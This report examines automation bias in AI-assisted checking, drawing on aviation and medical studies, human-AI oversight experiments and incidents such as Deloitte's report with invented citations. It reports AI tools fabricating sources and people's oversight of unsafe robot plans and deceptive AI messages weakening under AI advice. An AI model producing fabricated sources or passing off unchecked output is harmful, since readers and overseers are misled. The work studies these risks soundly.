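# Automation bias in AI-assisted checking, and how spot-checks and adjustable thresholds keep human review active

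## What AI checkers do and how analysts come to rely on them

Automation bias means relying on an automated tool's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits. It is now a concern for auditors, financial-crime investigators, document reviewers, fact-checkers and readers of medical images, many of whom work with AI tools that examine claims, records or pictures and flag those likely to be wrong. Here, "checker" means a tool of this kind, and "analyst" means the professional who reviews items with its help and is responsible for the result.

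A good checker finds errors that a tired person would overlook, but it also gives that person a reason to stop looking. If they do, any errors the checker misses end up in the audit opinion or the published article. Organisations have several ways to keep people checking. One is the spot-check, an independent review of a sample of items to estimate how many errors the normal review missed. Another is to adjust the checker's threshold, which sets how suspicious an item must look before it goes to a person. There is little direct evidence on working auditors and investigators. The classic experiments tested students or pilots on simulated flight instruments, and much of the later work comes from medicine and aviation security.

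### Three workplaces

Auditors search a company's journals, the entries that record its transactions, for signs of fraud. *AI in audit* (2025), published by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes a hypothetical firm that builds a tool to help with this search. The tool scores each journal by how unusual it is compared with the rest. If a company regularly posts transactions to an odd account, those journals can score low because they are common, so the firm adds fixed rules that flag odd combinations of accounts. Journals whose combined score reaches the threshold are classed as high risk, and the audit team must follow them up.

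As well as reviewing the high-risk list, the team has to judge whether the tool's scoring makes sense for this client. In the FRC case, the tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time of day. The values turn out to be correct. The team reasons that the unflagged journals with the same description may be the unusual ones, so it checks them too. Their transactions are genuine but their descriptions are wrong, which the team would have missed if it had reviewed only the flagged journals.

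A document reviewer in a lawsuit has to find the documents relevant to the dispute, often among hundreds of thousands. A relevance classifier trained on documents that reviewers have already labelled scores the rest, and people read the ones with high scores. The classifier looks for relevant documents instead of errors, but its misses go unseen just as an error checker's do, because nobody reads a relevant document with a low score. The reviewer decides what is relevant and what is confidential, and the law firm is responsible for making sure the search is complete.

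At a magazine, a fact-checker may run a draft through a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The model splits the draft into separate claims, compares each with source material and marks those that look unsupported. The fact-checker then opens the sources, calls people if necessary and decides whether to keep the wording. Language models usually give a reason for each verdict, and the reason can read well even when the verdict is wrong.

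Responsibility stays with the person in all three settings, and in auditing the rules are explicit. In March 2026 the regulator, the FRC, published guidance on generative and agentic AI, meaning tools that write text or carry out chains of tasks. Its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from the accountancy body ACCA, points out that the human auditor remains accountable whatever the tool. *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, from ICAEW, another accountancy body, discusses an auditor who uses AI to check contracts. The help is useful, but the auditor cannot treat the checking as done and still has to form a view.

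### Flags, passes and a week's work

An AI checker either flags an item for human review or passes it as sound. It normally scores each item and flags those that score at or above a threshold, so lowering the threshold sends more items to people. Its errors are either misses, where it passes a wrong item, or false alarms, where it flags a sound one.

Take an imaginary team that handles 10,000 items a week, of which 200 are wrong. Its checker sorts them like this:

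| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The prevalence, or share of all items that are wrong, is 2%. The checker finds 160 of the 200 wrong items, so its recall is 80%. About one in four of the items it flags is wrong. The elusion rate, or share of passed items that are wrong, is 0.43%, or about one in 234.

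Suppose the team reviews all 650 flags correctly and leaves the passes alone. It corrects 160 errors and hands over work that still contains 40, which are called escaped errors. The error rate has fallen from 2% to 0.4%, which many managers would reasonably count as a success. A real team, though, would not know that 40 errors had escaped. The software logs the number of flags and the number that analysts confirmed, but the missed errors are unmarked among the 9,350 passes.

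Each type of machine error can lead to a human one. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the checker did not flag it, which could happen with any of the 40 misses. A commission error is acting on the checker's output when it is wrong, such as "correcting" a sound figure because it was flagged, and any of the 490 false alarms could lead to one.

Commission errors can do great harm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were wrongfully prosecuted. The system did not use AI, but its users accepted its figures despite substantial contrary evidence, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

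### Why attention drifts away from the passes

Complacency, in the technical sense, is checking an automated tool less often or less closely than its reliability warrants. Some reduction in checking is sensible. If reviewing an item takes five minutes, an analyst in the imaginary team finds an error about every 20 minutes when reviewing flags, but needs nearly 20 hours to find one when reviewing passes. A busy analyst would therefore review the flags first and then move on to other work instead of the passes.

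A passed item that nobody opens causes no trouble that day, even if it is wrong, so each uneventful pass seems to confirm that leaving it alone was right. Even an analyst who keeps checking learns little. If the checker misses 40 wrong items a week, an analyst who re-examines 50 randomly chosen passes a week and never overlooks an error will find nothing in about 81% of weeks. If the checker deteriorates and misses 80 a week, the analyst will still find nothing in about 65% of weeks, so the change is hard to detect. Real analysts would notice even less, since people overlook rare errors more readily than common ones.

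Even diligent people who know a tool's limits can drift into relying on it. Kahn and colleagues quote an email by Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had tested the company's Autopilot driver assistance before the first fatal US accident that involved it. McNeill wrote that he had grown so comfortable with Autopilot that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and that he knew this was not a recommended use.

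### The reliability experiment

Aviation researchers discussed pilots' complacency long before they could show its effects in a laboratory. A 1970s NASA coding manual for classifying reported incidents defined it as "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) cites that definition and reports an experiment on what causes complacency.

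Twenty-four adults did a flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. They steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine handled the third task, watching four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the routine caught and repaired most of them. Participants were told to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also that the routine was imperfect and that they had to spot and fix any faults it missed.

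For the constant group, the routine caught either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block or 9 (56.25%) in every block, depending on the participant. For the variable group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ reliably in the first block, but in all eleven later blocks the variable group caught significantly more of the faults that the routine had missed. Its detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

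The level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose routine missed seven faults in every block were about as inattentive as people whose routine missed two, though these two constant-reliability subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed view that a person forms on first encountering a device and that each similar encounter reinforces. Such a view is less likely to take hold when the routine's reliability keeps changing.

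The full study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), appeared a year later. It used 40 participants in two experiments, who each flew four 30-minute sessions. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently under both conditions, and the difference disappeared.

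That last result is the best support for an explanation by attention. Participants could see the faults when they had nothing else to do, but missed them when other tasks competed for their attention and a steady routine seemed to be handling the gauges. In the 1992 experiment, the variable group monitored the gauges better without steering or managing fuel any worse, so the other tasks cannot simply have left too little capacity for monitoring. The constant group presumably had that capacity too.

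An AI checker with a fixed threshold is fairly close to the constant condition. In the FRC case, if the firm chooses a deep learning model (one built from a large neural network), it freezes the model before deployment so that it stops learning. This is sensible because auditors need to know which version produced a result, but a frozen model also lacks the variation that kept participants alert. The comparison is limited because participants could check a gauge at a glance, whereas checking a journal or a contract takes minutes, which probably makes skipping it more tempting. The experiment also covered only 24 people over two hours of simulated flight, so it cannot show what happens to an investigator after two years with the same software.

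### From cockpit aids to automation bias

The gauge routine acted by itself and left people to supervise, but many tools only advise and leave the decision to a person. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied such advisory tools through the 1990s. In *Automation bias* (1998), they and their colleagues traced omission and commission errors to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, people use a machine's advice as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, in place of the fuller search they would otherwise make, just as they use other handy cues.

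This counts as a bias only if people with the tool miss things that people without it would see. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a direct test. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated mission with 100 events that called for a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six more. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments were always right.

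Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six pieces of wrong advice, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it erred. If those rates held, the aid would no longer have improved the overall score once it erred on about a fifth of events.

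Because of this trade-off, the usual response to automation bias is to keep the tool and fix the human review. An overall accuracy figure can also mislead a manager, because the aided group scored higher overall but far lower on the events the human was there to catch.

The students relied on the aid even though they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. This fits poorly with the view that automation bias is excessive belief in machines, which is often how people explain it, and with ICAEW's description of it as the tendency to believe that machine-made outputs are correct. The students' answers about responsibility were a better clue. Those who said that the aid let them off-load the gauges and the map also missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44). Because this finding rests on 39 people and a questionnaire they filled in afterwards, it cannot establish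 which came first.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told only that they could verify the aid's advice, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must verify it and was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside each piece of advice. Neither working in pairs nor the on-screen prompt made a measurable difference. The explanation of errors reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 among students told only that they could verify. It did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole study.

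The split fits the attention account. Advice on the screen can remind the student of the warning. When the aid doesn't flag an event, the student gets no such reminder and has to be looking at the right instrument already. Errors that an AI checker misses are of this second type, so managers have reason to doubt that a training session on automation bias will do much about them.

### What the 2010 synthesis concluded

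Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), brought together research on complacency and research on automation bias, which had run separately for nearly two decades. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, as in the 1993 experiments. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and automation bias occurs in teams as well as in individuals. Simple practice does not eliminate complacency, and training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

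Skitka's results show that an explanation can reduce commission errors, so the safer reading of "prevent" is that instruction alone does not eliminate the problem, especially for omissions. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote before the current generation of AI tools, but later experiments with such tools have also found that people catch fewer errors when using them.

The claim about experts matters most for anyone who runs a team of qualified analysts, because professional standards may not protect those analysts from automation bias. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues put professional pilots into simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found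 this pattern only afterwards, in the pilots' own reports, so careful people may both feel accountable and check more. The finding also doesn't show managers how to make analysts feel accountable.

When the same pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. An analyst who signs a statement that an item was fully reviewed may likewise sincerely believe it and be wrong.

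## Measuring whether analysts still catch the checker's mistakes

An analyst who agrees with the checker all week may have examined every item or none, and the finished work can look the same either way. A manager can tell the difference only by testing analysts on items with known answers.

### Setting up the test

The manager collects some finished items and establishes the right answer for each, through expert review or from later events such as a proven fraud. The checker then processes the items, and the manager records which ones it gets wrong. Next, analysts judge the items, some with the checker's output on screen and some without it. Finally, the manager compares aided with unaided analysts, separately for the items the checker got right and the items it got wrong.

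The unaided analysts are essential for comparison. If aided analysts correct only 40% of the checker's mistakes, those items may simply be hard, and unaided analysts might also get only 40% of them right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents (doctors in specialist training) who assessed breast images, counted a response as automation bias when it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That rule is easy to apply, but it can overstate the tool's influence because some residents might have made the same mistake alone.

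The answer key has to be more accurate than the checker. Suppose the key and the checker are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no items, and their errors are unrelated. Half of the checker's apparent mistakes would be mistakes in the key, and analysts who rightly agreed with the checker would be marked wrong on those items.

The test also needs enough of the checker's mistakes. The imaginary team's checker misses 40 wrong items in 10,000, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two. A manager therefore has to add misses from other sources, such as client complaints and past corrections. With 40 misses, a measured catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 100, the margin is still about 9 points. A test set with so many errors may also keep analysts more alert than they are in their normal work, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

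Analysts should be randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, and both groups should otherwise be treated the same. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe two errors they had to correct. They scored each group by its most common answer to each question. In one dataset, they had mistakenly included old data in the unaided group, giving it about seven answers per question, compared with about three in the aided groups. This made the unaided group look better than it was, because the most common answer is more accurate when more people respond. In another dataset, their software discarded 26% of unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded almost none from one of the aided groups. This accounted for most of that aided group's apparent advantage.

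### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The test gives two conditional accuracies, meaning accuracies on a chosen subset of items:

- q₁ is the share of items that analysts get right when the checker is right.
- q₀ is the share of items that analysts get right when the checker is wrong. This is the catch rate.

If the checker is right on a share p of the items, the analysts' overall accuracy is p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀, where q₁ is their accuracy on the items the checker gets right and q₀ is their accuracy on the items it gets wrong. A good checker has a high p, so q₀ has little effect on the total. When the checker is right on 95% of items, a one-point rise in q₁ offsets a 19-point fall in q₀.

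The imaginary team shows how this can mislead a manager. The earlier calculation assumed that analysts reviewed all 650 flags perfectly. Suppose instead that they confirm 90% of the true flags, and find 70% of the wrong items when they have no flag to guide them. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that they never change a sound item.

| How the team works | Misses among the 160 errors the checker flags | Misses among the 40 errors it passes | Escaped errors | Overall accuracy |
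|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything without the checker | 48 | 12 | 60 | 99.40% |
| Reviews only the flags | 16 | 40 | 56 | 99.44% |
| Reviews the flags and reads the passes | 16 | 12 | 28 | 99.72% |

The catch rate on the checker's misses falls from 70% in the first row to zero in the second, although a manager comparing the two would see slightly better overall results for far less reading. The third row has half as many escaped errors as the second, with the same checker and equally skilled analysts.

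A single catch rate can hide analysts' failure to catch misses. Of the checker's 530 mistakes a week, 490 are false alarms and 40 are misses. A team that reviews only the flags and rejects every false alarm corrects 92% of the mistakes but catches none of the misses. Managers should therefore calculate separate catch rates for misses and false alarms.

The figure of 28 depends on analysts finding the checker's misses as easily as other errors. They may not, because a skilful forgery can fool both a person and a machine. If analysts working unaided found 75% of the errors that the checker flags but only 50% of those it passes, they would still find 70% overall. The team in the third row would then let 36 errors escape.

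### Two kinds of AI help, tested on 416 people

Shi and colleagues applied this split to 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Three people answered each question under each of three conditions, giving 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The participants were paid online workers, not professional analysts. Many questions resembled supervising an AI system, such as deciding whether its message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others tested factual knowledge or reasoning.

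One group worked unaided, and the other two each had a different kind of help. In Top-N, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, but people did not see how confident the model was. In iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini model split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

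Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with subtask delegation. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with Top-N, and on questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtask delegation. On questions that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 points with subtask delegation. For Top-N, this works out to about 220 fewer right answers where Sonnet was wrong and about 190 more where it was right, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

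Some of the lost corrections mattered for safety. In one set of detailed robot tasks, unaided people correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for people using Top-N and 84.9% for people using subtask delegation. Both aided groups did better than the unaided group on the safe plans, so a manager who looked only at how often people approved safe plans would have concluded that the help was working.

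People rarely noticed when the model's favourite answer was wrong, even though Top-N showed them alternatives to help them do so. When the favourite was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one in the deception dataset, and 16% in a dataset about which of two replies a user had preferred. The model's written reasons may have persuaded them, since they could not see its ranking.

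Subtask delegation was supposed to give people the uncertain parts of the work, but in the cultural knowledge dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions, it left none for the person to answer.

One question from the dataset on preferred replies shows how the smaller answers can steer someone. A user had asked about the harmful effects of music, and one of the two replies ended by mentioning a film. All three unaided people chose that reply, which the user had preferred. Gemini's filled-in answers were that the user's message did not mention a film, that the reference was irrelevant and that the other reply was better. All three people who saw those answers chose the other reply. The film may have come up earlier in the conversation, which none of them could see.

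The results varied widely between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, while Top-N lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions. For the factual questions, the model that helped people could not search the web, but Shi and colleagues judged whether the model was "right" using a version that could. People may therefore have seen worse advice than the model's score suggests. Throughout the study, "wrong" describes the model's answer in a separate test rather than the advice people saw, so 20.6% is not exactly the share of bad advice that people corrected.

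Shi and colleagues also describe their comparisons as observational. They ran the conditions as separate online studies, and their records do not establish that participants were randomly assigned. In the robot dataset, 11 people supplied all the unaided answers, while 43 took part in subtask delegation. Differences between the groups could explain some of the results. However, a less able group would probably have done worse whether the model was right or wrong. The aided groups did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, which is what we would expect if they relied on the model.

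### Choosing between the person and the model

If seeing the model's answer makes people copy it, an organisation could collect the person's answer and the model's answer separately, then choose between them. Shi and colleagues call this routing. Unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, while Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Pairing Sonnet with a second model instead of people would have helped less, because the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with human errors.

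The tested routers achieved almost none of this gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting the confidence scores, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people or the model alone.

The routers mostly relied on confidence, which was a weak guide. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini's about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors also came with no sign of doubt. On unsafe robot tasks, one rule rejected 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer on all five attempts. Another rule always chose Gemini and so lost all 418 corrections that people could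 have made.

An AI checker with a threshold also uses a score to decide which items people see. If the checker is confidently wrong about an item, the analyst may never open that item. Routing did not fully undo the effects of AI help either. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, routing with people who used Top-N was 7.2 points less accurate than routing with unaided people. For subtask delegation, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

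### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has the most direct tests of professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

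Experience helped, but even the experts were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong. These figures compare good advice with bad advice and include no comparison without advice, so they do not measure how many mistakes people missed because of the tool. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

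A smaller experiment found a sharper difference by experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. With so few readers in each group, one or two unusually careful people could account for much of the difference.

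AI training does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the other.

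These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in leading diagnoses on the other three would be about 29 points. ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much errors in the advice hurt the physicians' diagnoses, but not whether the physicians would have done better alone.

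### A tool that gets worse

A checker can also deteriorate after analysts have learned to trust it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant read that the AI was 96% accurate, then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. But the researchers had set the AI's advice to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

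The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, so the participants caught 58% of its mistakes there. They did worse than people working without the AI.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise. Their initial answers, which served as the unaided baseline, did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed. But after seeing the AI's advice, they were right on only 52% of the last ten recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Comparing two groups of 24 on one task is not enough to show whether judging first is a useful remedy, but here people who judged first still changed right answers to wrong ones.

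Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants who answered first lost confidence in their own initial judgements sooner than they lost trust in the AI, even though those judgements were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the tool.

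The failure in the experiment was more extreme than most real ones. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and in the last block the picture and sound came from different recordings, which should have made the malfunction easier to notice. A slower decline would probably be harder to spot, so a manager should not count on analysts to report that the checker is getting worse.

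### Professionals who resist the machine

People can also rely on a tool too little. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants were right 81% of the time with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they must have rejected some good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, but agreement between the two adds little if both rest on the same ambiguous shadow in an image.

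Algorithm aversion is a tendency to distrust and override algorithms. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on it have found it even when people know that the algorithm is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion and automation bias can coexist, since the same person can override good advice on one item and accept bad advice on the next. The two conditional accuracies measure these failings separately. A team that ignores a good checker will have a low q₁, and urging it to be more sceptical could make its work worse.

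In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people in the Netherlands defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. They found no greater tendency to follow the algorithm's advice, including among civil servants. In one earlier sample, people followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

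Comparing a machine with a human adviser tests whether people defer more to the machine, while comparing aided with unaided work tests whether advice leads them to make errors they would have avoided alone. A civil servant who trusts both advisers equally can still make such an error by following either one. The result still counts against the idea that people uniformly defer more to machines than to humans.

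Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that deference can depend on the direction of the mistake. They showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the mark was always wrong. All the teachers received a list showing which answers were right and which were wrong, and then gave their own mark.

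When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 points for those who thought a colleague had. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the effect to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI whether the marks were harsh or lenient, and they gave these ratings only after choosing their own mark.

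Harsh marks correspond most closely to an AI checker's false alarms, and lenient marks to its misses. If the result carries over, analysts would let an AI's false alarms stand more often than a colleague's but would treat its misses no differently. Marking a school exercise is very different from reviewing a suspicious payment, so a manager would need to measure catch rates for false alarms and misses separately to find out whether the result holds.

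## Following missed errors downstream and deciding how much to check

An analyst's catch rate covers only one stage of the work. Errors the analyst misses go on to a supervisor, a client or a database, where someone may still find them. To decide how much analysts should check, a manager needs to know at which later stages someone could catch an error and what the consequences would be if no one did.

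### Mapping the path of an item

The manager picks one type of item and lists everyone who handles it after the checker, ending with the person who acts on it. For each person, the manager notes what they see (the item, its source, or only a status such as "checked"), what they are meant to compare, and what record they leave. A person can catch an error only if they see something that conflicts with it. A supervisor who reads a summary without the contract behind it will miss a wrong figure unless the figure is absurd. The manager should therefore mark the last person who has both the item and its source, because later readers will find most errors only by luck or outside knowledge.

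Enough letters and emails survive from one Australian case to trace missed errors downstream. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for penalising benefit claimants who miss obligations such as job searches. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited works that do not exist. AI tools helped create these errors, which then passed through ordinary human review.

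| Stage | What people could compare | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools complete citations and shorten a case summary | Source list, draft citations, longer summary | Errors entered the draft |
| Deloitte's team reviews the output | Output and original sources | The team corrected some errors and missed others |
| The department reads the draft | Draft and its web links | An official listed broken links and page-number problems |
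| Outsiders read the published report | Report and their own knowledge | An academic noticed the false references |

The first two rows follow Deloitte's (2025) account in a September letter to Australia's finance department. The team's training had stressed comparing all AI output with source material. The third row comes from emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. Three days before the final report, an official sent Deloitte twelve formatting points, including three links that led to "page not found". Those links belonged to real sources. The invented book and article had no links, so testing links could not expose them.

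Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). One invented book appeared in six footnotes. When a journalist asked about it, Deloitte replied that the errors affected only footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation in the text attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

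The department then checked the citations line by line, but it marked two conflicting entries as accurate. Deloitte's two documents had placed the same article in different journals. Deloitte supplied corrected versions in September 2025. According to the web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), another corrected version replaced the final report in February 2026.

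In its September letter, Deloitte said that a review had taken place but missed some errors. In an apology to the department six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Both statements could be true if the review was cursory. The letters do not record who did the review, how long it took, or whether the reviewers opened the sources, so it is unclear whether automation bias or haste was to blame. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not change its findings. In letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the department complained that Deloitte had not told it that AI had caused the errors, and asked for A$97,587 back.

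Sometimes an error gets through because nobody ran the check. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew opinions after litigants pointed out errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. One judge said that a law clerk had used an AI tool to compile information from the case file, and that the court had published an early draft that skipped the standard review. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law and invented quotations among the errors in the two judges' orders. More careful reviewers can't catch errors in a draft they never receive, so this kind of failure calls for a rule that blocks publication until someone has signed off the review.

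Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, reported made-up sources in PwC's Middle East reports and counted PwC as the last of the four largest accounting firms to have such a case. These incidents cannot show how often errors get past review, because an error becomes news only if outsiders notice it.

### Why a second check catches less than expected

The imaginary team's checker misses 20% of wrong items, and its analysts miss 30% when they read without a flag. If the two sets of misses were independent, both would miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of wrong items, or 12 of the 200 each week.

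But errors that fool the checker often fool people too, so the figure to multiply by is the analysts' miss rate on the checker's misses. Suppose 40 of the 200 wrong items are hard to spot and 160 are easy:

| | Wrong items | Checker misses | Analyst then misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16.8 (70% of 24) |
| Easy | 160 | 16 (10%) | 3.2 (20% of 16) |
| All | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 (50% of 40) |

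An analyst with these miss rates who read all 200 wrong items would miss 30% of them (28 hard and 32 easy). But the checker has already removed most of the easy errors, so the analyst misses half of those that remain. As a result, 10% of the wrong items escape both, rather than the 6% that would escape if the analyst still missed only 30%.

This assumes that the analyst tries just as hard after the checker has passed an item. If the analyst trusts the checker and opens only half of the passed items, 20 of the checker's misses go unread and about 10 of the other 20 get through, so 15% of errors escape. If the analyst opens none, 20% escape and the second check adds nothing.

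A third reviewer helps even less. About 17 of the 20 remaining errors are hard, so someone with the analyst's skills would catch only about 8 of them.

How hard an error is to find depends on how people look for it. Someone who reads for sense or tests links can easily miss an invented book, while someone who searches a library catalogue can catch it in a minute. A second check therefore adds most when it uses a different method or different information. A second AI model may add little, since Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's. The manager can measure the overlap by giving the second reviewer known errors that the first check missed and counting how many the reviewer catches.

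### What a "checked" label does

The team's 9,350 passes might all be labeled "checked" even though nobody has opened any of them. A supervisor could reasonably assume that an analyst had compared each item with its source, and spend their time elsewhere. A label such as "software found nothing; source not opened" would prevent that misunderstanding, although a busy supervisor might still skip the item.

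*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) shows how false reassurance can affect a reviewer. In the experiment, language models looked for security flaws in computer code using notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. The researchers deliberately made some of the notes false. False assurances described a missing safety check as present, and false alarms described an existing check as missing.

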